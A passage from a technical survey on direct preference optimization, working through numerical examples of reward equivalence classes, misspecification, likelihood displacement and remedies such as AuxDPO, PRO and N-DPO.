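| Original rewards | 0 | 0.693 | 1.386 | 1.9 |
| 5 added to each | 5 | 5.693 | 6.386 | 281.98 |
| Average of zero under π_ref | −0.485 | 0.208 | 0.901 | 1.170 |
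| Log-ratio reward | −0.642 | 0.051 | 0.744 | 1 |

Adding 5 to each reward multiplies the normalizer by e⁵, or about 148.4, and raises its logarithm from 0.642 to 5.642. Subtracting 5.642 from the new rewards of 5, 5.693 and 6.386 gives −0.642, 0.051 and 0.744, the same values as subtracting 0.642 from the original rewards.

Setting the average reward to zero, as developers of reward models often do, also fixes the level, but it does not make the optimal policy easier to compute because the normalizer is still unknown. The log-ratio member has Z(x) = 1, so the optimal policy is π_ref(y|x) exp(r̂(x,y)/β). This member depends on the reference policy and on β. At β = 0.5, the same class has the log-ratio rewards −0.795, −0.101 and 0.592.

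Reinforcement learning can use any reward in the class, but Rafailov and colleagues point out that the choice affects training. Leaving out the soft value does not change the best policy, but it can make the gradient estimates noisy, so developers subtract a baseline, such as a learned estimate of the value or the score of a human-written response.

For any target policy, the theorem also identifies the one class of rewards for which that policy is optimal. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) take the target to be the distribution of responses that people themselves write. Preference training reaches this target only if the reward equals β times the log-ratio of human to reference probabilities, plus a function of the prompt. To test whether real preferences match this reward, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on human-written answers and scored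 responses by the log-ratio of the fine-tuned model's probability to the original model's. The score ranked human answers above the model's own in nearly every held-out pair. On three preference datasets, however, it predicted the labels only weakly, and no better than chance when the two responses had similar lengths. Labelers' preferences therefore need not match the reward that a particular target policy requires.

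### Positive probabilities and a finite normalizer

Rafailov and colleagues state Theorem 1 "under mild assumptions", which their appendix lists as β > 0 and π_ref(y|x) > 0 for every prompt and response. The proof also requires that Z(x) is finite and that the policy can take any form.

Language models normally satisfy the condition on π_ref, because the softmax function that produces their token probabilities never returns exactly zero. A developer can break this condition by blocking certain tokens or cutting off unlikely ones. Suppose a filter removes C from the reference policy and rescales A and B to 0.625 and 0.375. The optimal policy then gives C zero probability whatever its reward, and C's log-ratio is log(0/0), which is undefined. Rewards of 0 and ln 4 for C lead to the same optimal policy, even though they imply that C beats A 50% and 80% of the time, respectively. These rewards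 belong to different classes, and neither class has a log-ratio member. If training instead gave C some probability, its log-ratio reward and the KL penalty would both be infinite. The theorem still holds for A and B, whose log-ratio rewards differ by the correct amount, ln 2.

Z(x) is finite whenever the model has a maximum response length, because the sum then has finitely many terms. It is also finite for responses of any length if the rewards have an upper limit. It can be infinite if neither the lengths nor the rewards have an upper limit. Suppose there is one response of each length n, with probability 1/2ⁿ under the reference policy and reward n. At β = 1, the terms of Z(x) are (e/2)ⁿ, which grow with n, so the sum diverges. Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the sum infinite, so the class has no log-ratio member. At β = 2, each term is about 0.824 times the one before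 it, the sum is about 4.69, and the class has a log-ratio member. Developers cap the length of responses, so this is rarely a practical concern.

### When the network cannot reach the log-ratio member

Theorem 1 makes the strong assumption that π can be any assignment of probabilities to responses, as if the model stored a separate number for every prompt and response. A network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, and changing one parameter changes the probabilities of many responses. The log-ratio member of a class always exists, but it may be the log-ratio of a policy that the network cannot represent.

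Suppose that a network can raise or lower the probability of A but always keeps B and C in their reference ratio of 3 to 2. Its log-ratio rewards for B and C are equal, so it cannot give them the rewards 0.051 and 0.744. V(x) still cancels from every comparison, but the fitted policy depends on which comparisons labelers made. If they compared only A with B, DPO would match the reward gap of ln 2 and give A a probability of 0.333. If they compared only A with C, it would match ln 4 and give A a probability of 0.2. An equal mixture of the two comparisons would give A a probability of 0.267.

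The penalized objective has a single optimal policy for this network. It treats B and C as one option, whose reward is the average of their rewards weighted by the reference ratio, 0.6 × 0.693 + 0.4 × 1.386 = 0.970. The best available policy gives A a probability of 0.275, regardless of which responses the labelers compared. Any other rewards for B and C with the same weighted average would lead to the same policy. For example, both responses could have a reward of 0.970, but C would then beat A 72.5% of the time instead of 80%. With this network, rewards that share an optimal policy can therefore predict different comparisons, which cannot happen when policies are unrestricted.

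Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, develop this point into a general theory. They assume that labels follow Bradley–Terry for some true reward r, and prove that DPO chooses, from the log-ratio rewards the network can reach, the one that minimizes

Σ n(x,y,y′) × KL(p_r ‖ p_r̂).

Here n(x,y,y′) is the number of times the pair appears in the data, and p_r and p_r̂ are the probabilities that y beats y′ under the true reward and the fitted one. If some reachable reward matches the true preferences, the minimum is zero and DPO finds the same policy as RLHF. If none does, the model is misspecified, and the pair counts determine how DPO trades off errors on different pairs.

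The compromise can make the policy worse than the one it started from. Gopalan and colleagues construct a case with three responses, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Training starts from θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. In this network, anything that raises y₁ relative to y₃ also lowers y₂, the best response. Now suppose that almost all comparisons are between y₁ and y₃. Labelers prefer y₁, and DPO raises θ until βθ matches the true reward gap of 1. With β = 10, the results are:

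| Policy | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, θ = 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.000 |
| DPO, θ = 0.1 | 0.367 | 0.301 | 0.332 | 1.968 |
| Best under the penalized objective, θ = −0.053 | 0.316 | 0.351 | 0.333 | 2.018 |

The DPO policy implies that y₁ beats y₂ 88% of the time, while the true figure is 27%. More data would not help, because the calculation assumes unlimited, correctly generated labels and exact minimization of the loss. The reference policy also gives every response a non-negligible probability. The outcome depends on the mix of comparisons. If all three pairs are equally common, DPO moves toward y₂, as it should. It moves in the wrong direction only if comparisons of y₁ with y₃ outnumber each of the other two kinds by more than about 3.65 to 1.

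RLHF avoids the error because it uses comparisons and policy parameters in separate stages. An accurate reward model learns all three rewards, and the second stage then looks for the best policy that the network can represent. Gopalan and colleagues show that, for large β, two rewards lead this stage to the same policy if their difference δ(x,y) satisfies

Σ ρ(x) π_ref(y|x) δ(x,y) ∇log π_ref(y|x) = 0,

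where ρ(x) is the probability of the prompt, the sum runs over prompts and responses, and the gradient is with respect to the network's parameters. A function of the prompt alone always satisfies this condition. A network with few parameters allows many other solutions, so its equivalence classes are wider than those of Theorem 1. In the three-response case, the reward of y₃ can take any value without changing the best policy, to a first approximation. Yet comparisons involving y₃ are what led DPO astray.

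Their remedy, AuxDPO, gives each response in the training data an adjustable number δ and adds it to the log-ratio reward inside the loss. A penalty keeps these numbers close to the solutions of the equation above, so they can absorb the part of the labelers' preferences that the network cannot express without pulling the policy away from the RLHF solution. Gopalan and colleagues compared AuxDPO with DPO on three models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using two benchmarks and training data either from the benchmark itself or from elsewhere. AuxDPO improved more than DPO in all 12 comparisons. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on general preference data, its accuracy on the MMLU-Pro exam questions rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. These results support the method, but they are weaker evidence for the diagnosis, because nobody measured how far the true reward was from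 those the network can express, and the extra variables could help for other reasons, such as absorbing noisy labels. The theory also assumes a large β, which keeps the policy close to the reference, whereas the original DPO experiments used 0.1 by default.

### Representing a reward and learning it

A network may be able to represent a good policy and still have trouble learning it from comparisons. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) first gives conditions under which DPO and RLHF return the same policy for any preference dataset, however small. The reward model and the policy must cover the same set of reward functions, training must find the exact optimum at each stage, and the network must be able to represent the policy that minimizes the DPO loss over all policies. The two methods then agree because, by the change of variables behind DPO, they fit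 the same reward up to a function of the prompt, and the reinforcement learning stage only converts that reward into its optimal policy.

Their experiments approximated these conditions on the task of summarizing Reddit posts. They trained reward models and policies from the same checkpoint on the same human comparisons, with Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the DPO loss for both methods to rule out differences between optimizers. In the two-stage version, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. The extra stage raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, by about 10 to 12 percentage points across a range of dataset sizes, although in theory it should have made no difference.

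Swamy and colleagues found evidence against several explanations as full accounts, including the benefit of fresh samples in themselves and the use of more prompts. The explanation that survived their tests is that scoring a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model only has to score a finished summary, while a policy has to choose the first word well, which requires taking into account every way the summary might continue. Learning a reward in log-ratio form means learning the policy, so it is just as hard. Consistent with this, reward models in log-ratio form predicted held-out human choices less accurately than ordinary reward models of the same size. A reward model much smaller than the policy also picked out good summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy.

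The explanation also predicts that the advantage should disappear when the reward is no easier to learn than the policy. For two-word summaries, which are hardly more difficult to write than to judge, the extra stage added about one percentage point at most. It added nothing when the researchers scored summaries by their word overlap with a hidden reference text, a reward that is as hard to learn as the summaries themselves. These experiments do not fully separate this explanation from misspecification of the kind that Gopalan and colleagues describe, which would also favor a separate reward model and might also shrink for very short responses. In either case, the correspondence between rewards and policies is exact in theory, but it is much easier to compute a reward from a policy, which takes a logarithm, than to find the policy for a given reward, which takes reinforcement learning.

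### A disputed condition on the reference policy

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence needs a further assumption even when the policy is unrestricted. In their view, the RLHF-optimal policy must give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. From the formula for π*,

log[π*(y_w|x)/π*(y_l|x)] = log[π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] + [r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)]/β.

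The left side is negative if the reference policy favors the rejected response strongly enough to outweigh the reward gap. Their Theorem 3.5 states that DPO and RLHF optimize equivalent objectives if and only if the left side is positive for every pair in the data.

The running example contradicts the "only if" half. For C against A, the reference policy contributes ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.916. At β = 1, the reward term is 1.386, the total is 0.470, and the condition holds. At β = 2, the reward term falls to 0.693 and the total is −0.223, so the condition fails. It fails for the other two pairs as well. But if labelers choose C over A 80% of the time, the expected DPO loss for this pair is

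−0.8 log σ(m) − 0.2 log σ(−m),

where m is the difference in log-ratio rewards. It is lowest at m = ln 4, and the RLHF-optimal policy has exactly this difference: 2 × (−0.223 + 0.916) = 1.386. The other pairs match too. DPO and RLHF both arrive at the probabilities 0.378, 0.320 and 0.302.

The proof reaches a different conclusion because its assumption about the labels changes between its two halves. The "if" half uses Bradley–Terry labels, under which the weaker response sometimes wins, while the "only if" half assumes that the same response wins every time. Under that second assumption, the loss always falls as the gap widens, so DPO overshoots the RLHF solution. This step does not use the failed condition, and it also works at β = 1, where the condition holds. The divergence is caused by the unanimous labels, as in the examples of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues. Yang and colleagues acknowledge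 in an appendix that the algebraic substitution behind DPO is valid whatever the sign of the left side.

Their paper shows that the best policy under the KL-penalized objective that the two methods share can still favor the response that people like less, and that the DPO loss can fall steadily while the policy does so. Yang and colleagues estimated that this applies to 45.5% of preference pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. That estimate depends on the scale of the rewards, and larger reward gaps would lower it. The average reward term was only 0.20, which at this β means a reward gap of 0.02. Under Bradley–Terry, a gap that small means that labelers prefer the better response just 50.5% of the time.

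Developers who want the preferred response to rank above the rejected one need a different objective. Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimization (CPO), which subtracts an offset from the DPO margin. The offset is larger for responses that are improbable under the reference policy. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, CPO won 32.6% of comparisons and DPO won 28.9%. The difference grew when Yang and colleagues first degraded the reference policy by training it on rejected responses. With 20% of the data used in this way, CPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 27.6% on AlpacaEval 2, against 17.2% for DPO. These results show that DPO depends heavily on a good reference policy, but not that it departs from RLHF, because the study did not include an RLHF model trained from the degraded references.

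### What defenders of the theorem can claim

None of these papers refutes Theorem 1. If the reference policy gives every response a positive probability and Z(x) is finite, each class has exactly one log-ratio member, and restricting the search to log-ratio rewards excludes no set of Bradley–Terry preferences. Some of the critics also prove results that support DPO. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO recovers the RLHF policy whenever the network can represent the log-ratio member of the true reward's class, and Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF agree on any dataset under their conditions.

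They can add that the comparison with RLHF often favors RLHF unfairly. In the three-response case, the two-stage method does better because its reward model is accurate. A real reward model is also a limited network, and if it cannot represent the true reward, its fit will depend on the pair counts in the same way. The case also relies on a policy with one parameter, while language models have billions and can adjust many responses almost independently.

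Rafailov and colleagues proved that a suitable policy exists among all possible policies. They did not prove that a given network can represent that policy, or that training on a given set of comparisons will find it, so they cannot conclude from the theorem that DPO loses nothing in practice. In the summarization experiments, a separate reward model produced better policies than DPO from the same human labels.

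## What the cancellation leaves undetermined about probabilities

By Theorem 1 of the DPO paper, each class of equivalent rewards corresponds to exactly one policy. A dataset that identified the class would therefore also identify the policy, but real preference data rarely identify the class. A comparison of two responses gives information only about the gap between their rewards, not about any other response. Many classes of rewards share that gap, and their policies differ but have the same DPO loss.

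### One comparison fixes one ratio

Suppose labelers compare only A and C in the running example and choose C 80% of the time. The DPO loss is lowest when the two log-ratio rewards differ by ln 4. With β = 1, this means

[π(C)/0.2] / [π(A)/0.5] = 4, so π(C)/π(A) = 1.6.

The three probabilities must also sum to 1, which makes two equations for three unknowns. If π(A) = a, every policy of the form (a, 1 − 2.6a, 1.6a) is a solution, for any a between 0 and about 0.385. Two of these solutions appear below the reference policy:

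| Policy | A | B | C | Average DPO loss | Penalized objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.693 | 0.485 |
| Optimal | 0.263 | 0.316 | 0.421 | 0.500 | 0.642 |
| Alternative | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.500 | 0.263 |

The alternative policy makes both compared responses less probable than they are under the reference, and it raises the probability of B, which no labeler saw, from 0.3 to 0.74. It scores worse on the penalized objective than the reference itself, but its DPO loss is as low as the optimal policy's.

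The alternative policy would be correct if B's reward were ln 12.3 instead of ln 2. With rewards of 0, ln 12.3 and ln 4 for A, B and C, the products are 0.5, 3.7 and 0.8. They sum to 5, and dividing by 5 gives probabilities of 0.10, 0.74 and 0.16. Comparisons of A with C cannot show which of the two rewards B has. A fall in the probability of a preferred response is therefore not always a mistake, since C can be better than A and still worse than other responses.

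*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (Jiang, Huang and Wei, 2024) points out that multiplying both responses' probabilities by the same number M leaves the loss unchanged. It concludes that the optimal policy is "undefined" when there are not enough constraints. "Not unique", the phrase it uses for IPO, is more accurate. The set of best policies is well defined in the example, and M cannot exceed 1.46 when applied to the optimal policy, because the two probabilities would then sum to more than 1. "Undefined" better describes unanimous labels, for which no policy attains the lowest loss. The paper also concludes that the KL penalty fails, which is partly right, because β still controls the gap between A and C but no longer limits how far the rest of the policy moves. The alternative policy's KL divergence from the reference is 0.47, compared with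 0.16 for the optimal policy.

Both probabilities can also rise. *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with reference probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 and a target that requires the preferred response to be 20 times as probable as the rejected one. Rising to 0.4 and 0.02 meets the target, and so does falling to 0.004 and 0.0002. The rise is limited because the two probabilities cannot total more than 1, but they can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

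### How many comparisons a unique answer needs

One more comparison determines all three probabilities. If labelers also prefer B to A two-thirds of the time, then π(B)/π(A) must be 2 × 0.3/0.5 = 1.2. The probabilities of A, B and C are then in the ratio 1 : 1.2 : 1.6. These terms add up to 3.8, so π(A) = 1/3.8 ≈ 0.263 and the policy is the optimal one. Comparing B with C instead would also determine the probabilities.

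In general, n responses need at least n − 1 comparisons, with a chain of comparisons connecting every pair of responses. If the comparisons leave g separate groups, they determine the ratios within each group but not how the groups share the total probability, so g − 1 numbers remain free.

No language model dataset has nearly this coverage. The widely used UltraFeedback dataset has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, and its common paired version keeps only the highest-scoring response and one other. Even a full ranking of nine responses fixes only eight ratios, a tiny fraction of those needed for a unique answer. *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors* (2026) therefore interprets a DPO fit as constraining the margins between the compared responses, without identifying the probabilities of all responses.

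### Likelihood displacement

The probability of preferred responses often falls during DPO training. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this "likelihood displacement". They define it as a drop in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the loss also falls. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

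Their simplest experiments used one-token responses to a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. After ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they trained three models with DPO on a single pair. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. Much of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes", a harmless shift. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

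The loss permits such outcomes, but the network's structure determines whether they happen. A language model computes a score for each possible next token, and the softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their total. Suppose A, B and C are single tokens with independently adjustable scores. Each gradient step on the comparison raises C's score, lowers A's by the same amount and leaves B's alone. Training ends with C's score up by ln 2 and A's down by ln 2, which gives products of 0.25, 0.3 and 0.4. Dividing these by their total gives the optimal policy. The result is optimal partly by luck, because the procedure treats B as if its reward were halfway between the other two, as it is in this example. But C's probability can only rise under these conditions.

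Real scores are not independent. Each is the inner product of the token's vector, W, and a hidden vector that the network computes from the prompt. A training step that favors C over A moves the hidden vector in the direction W_C − W_A, which changes every token's score. If B's vector has a large component in that direction, B's score can rise more than C's. For example, if each increase of 1 in C's score relative to A's comes with an increase of 1.81 in B's, training on A and C alone ends at the alternative policy, (0.10, 0.74, 0.16).

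Razin and colleagues prove that this is how the other tokens' log-probabilities change in the one-token case, up to a shared constant. The vectors for "No" and "Never" have much in common, and the common part cancels in the subtraction. The remaining direction may have little to do with the meaning of "No", and "Yes" may lie along it. For longer responses, they derive a similarity score called CHES:

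CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²,

where H_w and H_l are the sums of the hidden vectors over the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses. A higher score predicts more displacement. They tested this by training on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs from five points in the CHES ranking. The higher the score, the more the preferred responses' log-probability fell, and pairs with low scores made it rise. Edit distance, an earlier proposal for measuring similarity, did not predict displacement.

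Displacement undermined an experiment that trained models to refuse unsafe requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 74.4% of the training prompts before DPO and 33.4% after it, even though the refusal was preferred in every pair that contained one refusal and one compliant answer. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, so training raised the probability of one refusal relative to a similar one, and probability shifted to compliant answers. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. Adding a supervised term on the preferred responses also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less.

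### A penalty that covers only the labeled responses

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that deriving DPO with a KL penalty summed only over responses in the preference data gives exactly the same loss as the original penalty, which covers all responses. The original penalty's wider coverage is therefore no reason to expect the DPO loss to constrain B.

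In the running example, suppose the penalty applies to A and C but not to B. The policy that maximizes this weaker objective is (0.092, 0.761, 0.147). The ratio of C to A is still 1.6, but both have lost probability to B, whose probability can now grow without penalty. Pipano and colleagues also prove that if some unseen response has at least as high a reward as every labeled one, the weaker objective's best policy gives each labeled response at most 1/e, or 37%, of its reference probability. These results apply to optimal policies, not to the steps of training, but the group's experiments suggest that training also lowers the probability of labeled responses. Over four passes through a set of Reddit summaries, 99.63% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass continued to lose it in each later pass.

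Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, trace the same problem to a part of the loss itself. They call it likelihood underdetermination: the loss stays the same when the log-probabilities of both responses shift by the same amount. For a single label with margin m = r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l), the DPO loss splits into two parts:

−log σ(m) = −m/2 − ½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)].

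The first part favors the labeled winner. The second is the same whichever response wins and is smallest at m = 0, so it penalizes any gap between the two log-ratio rewards. At the optimal policy, if C is labeled as preferred to A, the two parts sum to −0.693 + 0.916 = 0.223, as before. Guo and colleagues prove a matching result for the average loss, and call the first part the optimizer and the second the regularizer.

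Because the regularizer needs no labels, a developer could in principle apply it to every pair of possible responses, and it would then be lowest only when the policy equals the reference. Ordinary DPO computes it only on labeled pairs, so the probabilities of the two responses in a pair can scale up or down together without changing it. With the full regularizer, every unseen response has the same ratio of trained to reference probability at the optimum, and responses that labelers favor on balance have a higher ratio. This rules out the alternative policy, under which the ratio is 2.47 for B and 0.8 for C. With one labeled pair per prompt, the preferred response must also gain probability, because its ratio is the highest and the average ratio under the reference policy is 1.

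The full regularizer has far too many terms to compute, so PRO combines all the unseen responses into one "hyper-response". Its probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labeled responses, so computing it requires no extra sampling. PRO-P, the version for paired data, amounts to DPO with added ties between each labeled response and the hyper-response.

The added ties affect the solution. In the example, B is the only unseen response. If it has half the weight in the regularizer and A and C have a quarter each, PRO-P gives (0.392, 0.319, 0.289). C gains probability, but the gap between the log-ratio rewards of C and A is 0.61 instead of 1.39. The ties amount to an assumption that unseen responses are as good as the labeled ones, which makes the solution unique and keeps the policy closer to the reference. The assumption also limits the gap when labels are unanimous. If labelers always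 chose C, the gap would level off at about 1.06, whereas under DPO it would grow without limit.

Guo and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on the Anthropic-HH dataset of about 170,000 comparisons. DPO's responses became much longer as training went on and its win rate dropped, while both measures stayed steady under PRO. They also trained Mistral-7B-sft on UltraFeedback and reported each method's best results over a range of β:

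| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench | IFEval | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.69 | 4.87 | 2.40 | 51.54 |
| DPO | 18.36 | 5.52 | 19.22 | 61.77 |
| PRO-P | 20.21 | 6.06 | 29.02 | 61.26 |

The largest gain over DPO is on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. DPO scores slightly higher on the ARC science questions and on AlpacaEval 2 without the length correction (19.80 against 19.56).

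Because the optimizer acts on one response at a time, PRO can also use good/bad labels on single responses. With 99% of the good responses discarded, PRO's win rate was 5.57%, but a stronger regularizer raised it to 57.21%, above the 53.37% it achieved with the full dataset. The regularizer's strength therefore matters a great deal when data are scarce.

### Keeping the pair's total probability

Another remedy fixes the total probability of the two compared responses. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, begin with the penalty

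λ { log( [π_θ(y_w|x) + π_θ(y_l|x)] / [π_ref(y_w|x) + π_ref(y_l|x)] ) }²,

where λ sets its strength. The penalty is zero when the pair's total is the same as under the reference policy. Asadi and colleagues had proposed the same constraint in 2025, along with another that makes the two log-ratio rewards sum to zero. Either constraint, together with the ratio of 1.6, determines the policy. Keeping the total at 0.7 gives (0.269, 0.300, 0.431), and the zero-sum rule gives (0.25, 0.35, 0.40). Both are close to the optimal policy because B's reward lies between the other two. If B's reward were ln 12.3, both would be badly wrong, because the optimal policy would then take most of the probability away from A and C.

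For long responses, Im and colleagues replace each probability with its length-normalized version, π(y|x)^(1/|y|), where |y| is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and it makes the penalty more stable, but the penalty no longer preserves the pair's total probability. Take two 100-token responses in which every token has probability 0.5. If training raises this to 0.51 in one response and lowers it to 0.49 in the other, the penalty is still zero. But the first response is now 7.2 times as probable as before and the second 0.13 times, so their total probability is 3.7 times as high.

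N-DPO adds the penalty to a length-normalized DPO loss, and N-SimPO adds it to SimPO, which uses length-normalized probabilities and no reference model in its main loss. Im and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback. In the table, the first number is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, and the second is the average change from the starting model on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

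| Method | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.66, −2.80 | 21.72, −3.25 | 8.96, −1.58 |
| N-DPO | 25.48, −0.98 | 24.97, +3.04 | 9.88, +0.72 |
| SimPO | 26.34, −3.27 | 26.74, +1.14 | 5.15, −0.73 |
| N-SimPO | 26.05, −3.41 | 25.54, +3.69 | 8.70, −4.81 |

N-DPO beats DPO on both measures for all three models, while N-SimPO's results are mixed. The abstract reports relative gains for Llama of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and more than 9% on general benchmarks. The benchmark average does rise by 9.7%, from 64.95 with DPO to 71.24 with N-DPO, but the AlpacaEval 2 score rises by only 15%, from 21.72 to 24.97.

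The penalty accounts for only part of the improvement. In a separate test, adding it to length-normalized DPO raised the score with Llama from 28.50 to 29.41. It added 1.9 points with Mistral and 0.7 with OLMo. These scores don't match the main results, where N-DPO scored 24.97 with Llama, so they show the penalty's contribution only roughly.

The evidence on displacement is also mixed. For Llama, the likelihood of the preferred responses held steady under N-DPO. For Mistral, however, the average log-ratio per token was −0.48 with N-DPO and −0.30 with DPO, and for OLMo it was −0.38 with N-DPO and −0.16 with DPO. The N-DPO runs used learning rates about three times as high, which may explain some of the difference.

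### Whether neglecting Z causes displacement

Im and colleagues attribute displacement to the missing partition function. They argue that because Z(x) cancels, nothing in the loss encourages the model to keep its rewards normalized. They illustrate this with three responses whose likelihoods start at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Training lowers the likelihoods of the first two while the third stays at 0.3. The partition function therefore falls below 1, which inflates the third response's probability.

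A language model cannot behave this way. The softmax function divides by the total at every token, so the probabilities of complete responses always sum to 1, and if two fall, the third must rise. Im and colleagues acknowledge, when they introduce their method, that the partition function of a softmax model is always 1. The probabilities sum to 1 under both the optimal and the alternative policy.

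Their argument does hold in a weaker form. If the rewards of A and C are 0 and ln 4, the normalizer Z(x) is 1.9 when B's reward is ln 2 and 5 when it is ln 12.3. A and C contribute 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 in both cases, so their share of the probability is 1.3/1.9 = 68% or 1.3/5 = 26%. Someone who knew Z(x) and the rewards of A and C could therefore work out how much probability to leave for everything else. But this works only because Z(x) includes B's reward, and comparisons of A with C give no information about B's reward. If a separate reward model were trained on the same comparisons, its estimate of B's reward would also be a guess. The cancellation therefore loses no information that was in the data. To determine where the remaining probability should go, a developer has to add more comparisons, an assumption such as PRO's ties, or an absolute target for each response, as in quantile reward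 policy optimization (QRPO).

### Other explanations

Underdetermination explains why displacement can happen, and the similarity of the paired responses helps explain when it does. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) accepts this link and proposes using similar pairs only as signals about which direction improves the model, without fitting a fixed loss to them. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) lists a related explanation, gradient entanglement, in which the updates for the preferred and rejected responses are coupled, so lowering the probability of one can also lower the probability of the other.

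Im and colleagues also found that a few tokens account for much of the fall. In Llama's responses, DPO changed most tokens' log-probabilities by less than 2.5, but the log-probability of the worst-affected token typically fell by about 10. That drop alone makes the whole response about 22,000 times less probable. This may explain how a model can keep writing well while the likelihood of its preferred responses falls sharply. The finding shows where in a response probability falls, but not which other responses gain it, so it is compatible with the similarity explanation.

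*From r to Q* (2024) argues that the fall should be expected when developers first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses. If the reference then reproduces the distribution of those responses, the average of log[π_θ/π_ref] over them equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference. In the running example, the optimal policy's average over responses drawn from the reference is −0.157. This accounts for some of the fall, but Razin and colleagues found similar displacement in base models that had skipped the fine-tuning step, so that step is not necessary.

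A model's responses can improve while the likelihood of the preferred responses falls. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts. As the likelihood of the preferred summaries fell, win rates rose at first and declined only after the likelihood had dropped past a certain point. Asadi and colleagues also found that raising the preferred response's probability did not always produce the best model, and that models usually performed best when some unseen responses gained probability.

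## Other divergences, length weighting and multi-turn dialogue

The derivation of DPO assumes a KL penalty and a reward for a complete response that the model writes without interruption. Some later methods use other penalties to keep responses varied or to limit overtraining. Others divide log-probabilities by length, weight individual tokens, or train agents whose transcripts include text from tools and users. In several of these methods, a term that depends only on the prompt still cancels, but that term is often not β log Z(x), and sometimes other terms remain.

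### Replacing the KL penalty

An f-divergence measures how far a policy has moved by applying a function f to the ratio t = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x):

D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) f(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), with f(1) = 0.

Choosing f(t) = t log t gives the KL divergence used in DPO, which this literature calls the reverse KL. Choosing f(t) = −log t gives the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), with the two policies swapped.

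Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, derived a DPO loss for this family. The policy must maximize expected reward minus β D_f, subject to two constraints: its probabilities sum to 1, and none is negative. Lagrange's method attaches a multiplier to each constraint. Call them λ(x) for the sum and α(x,y) ≥ 0 for the probability of response y. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y|x) to zero gives

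r(x,y) = β f′(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + λ(x) − α(x,y).

All responses to a prompt share λ(x), so it cancels in a comparison. α(x,y) belongs to one response and does not cancel. However, the optimum also satisfies α(x,y) π*(y|x) = 0, so α is zero for every response that keeps some probability. If all responses do, the loss for one comparison is

−log σ( β f′(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β f′(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

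For the reverse KL, f′(t) = log t + 1, so λ(x) = V(x) − β, which is −0.358 in the running example. For other divergences, λ(x) may have no simple formula, but computing the loss does not require one.

The constraint that the policy's probabilities sum to one subtracts a term λ(x) from the reward, so the optimal policy is π_ref times the inverse of f′ at (r − λ(x))/β. Wang and colleagues first tried to write it as π_ref times the inverse of f′ at r/β, divided by a normalizer Z(x). That formula is wrong for most divergences other than the reverse KL, because subtracting λ(x) is equivalent to dividing by a normalizer only when the inverse of f′ is an exponential. Solving the formula for the reward also puts Z(x) inside f′, where it cancels only under the reverse KL.

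The forward KL illustrates the correct version, with f′(t) = −1/t and therefore π*(y|x) = β π_ref(y|x)/(λ(x) − r(x,y)). With β = 1, the probabilities sum to 1 when λ = 1.821, which gives 0.275, 0.266 and 0.460 for A, B and C. The ratio π_ref/π* is 1.821 for A and 0.435 for C, and the difference, 1.386, is the original reward gap between them.

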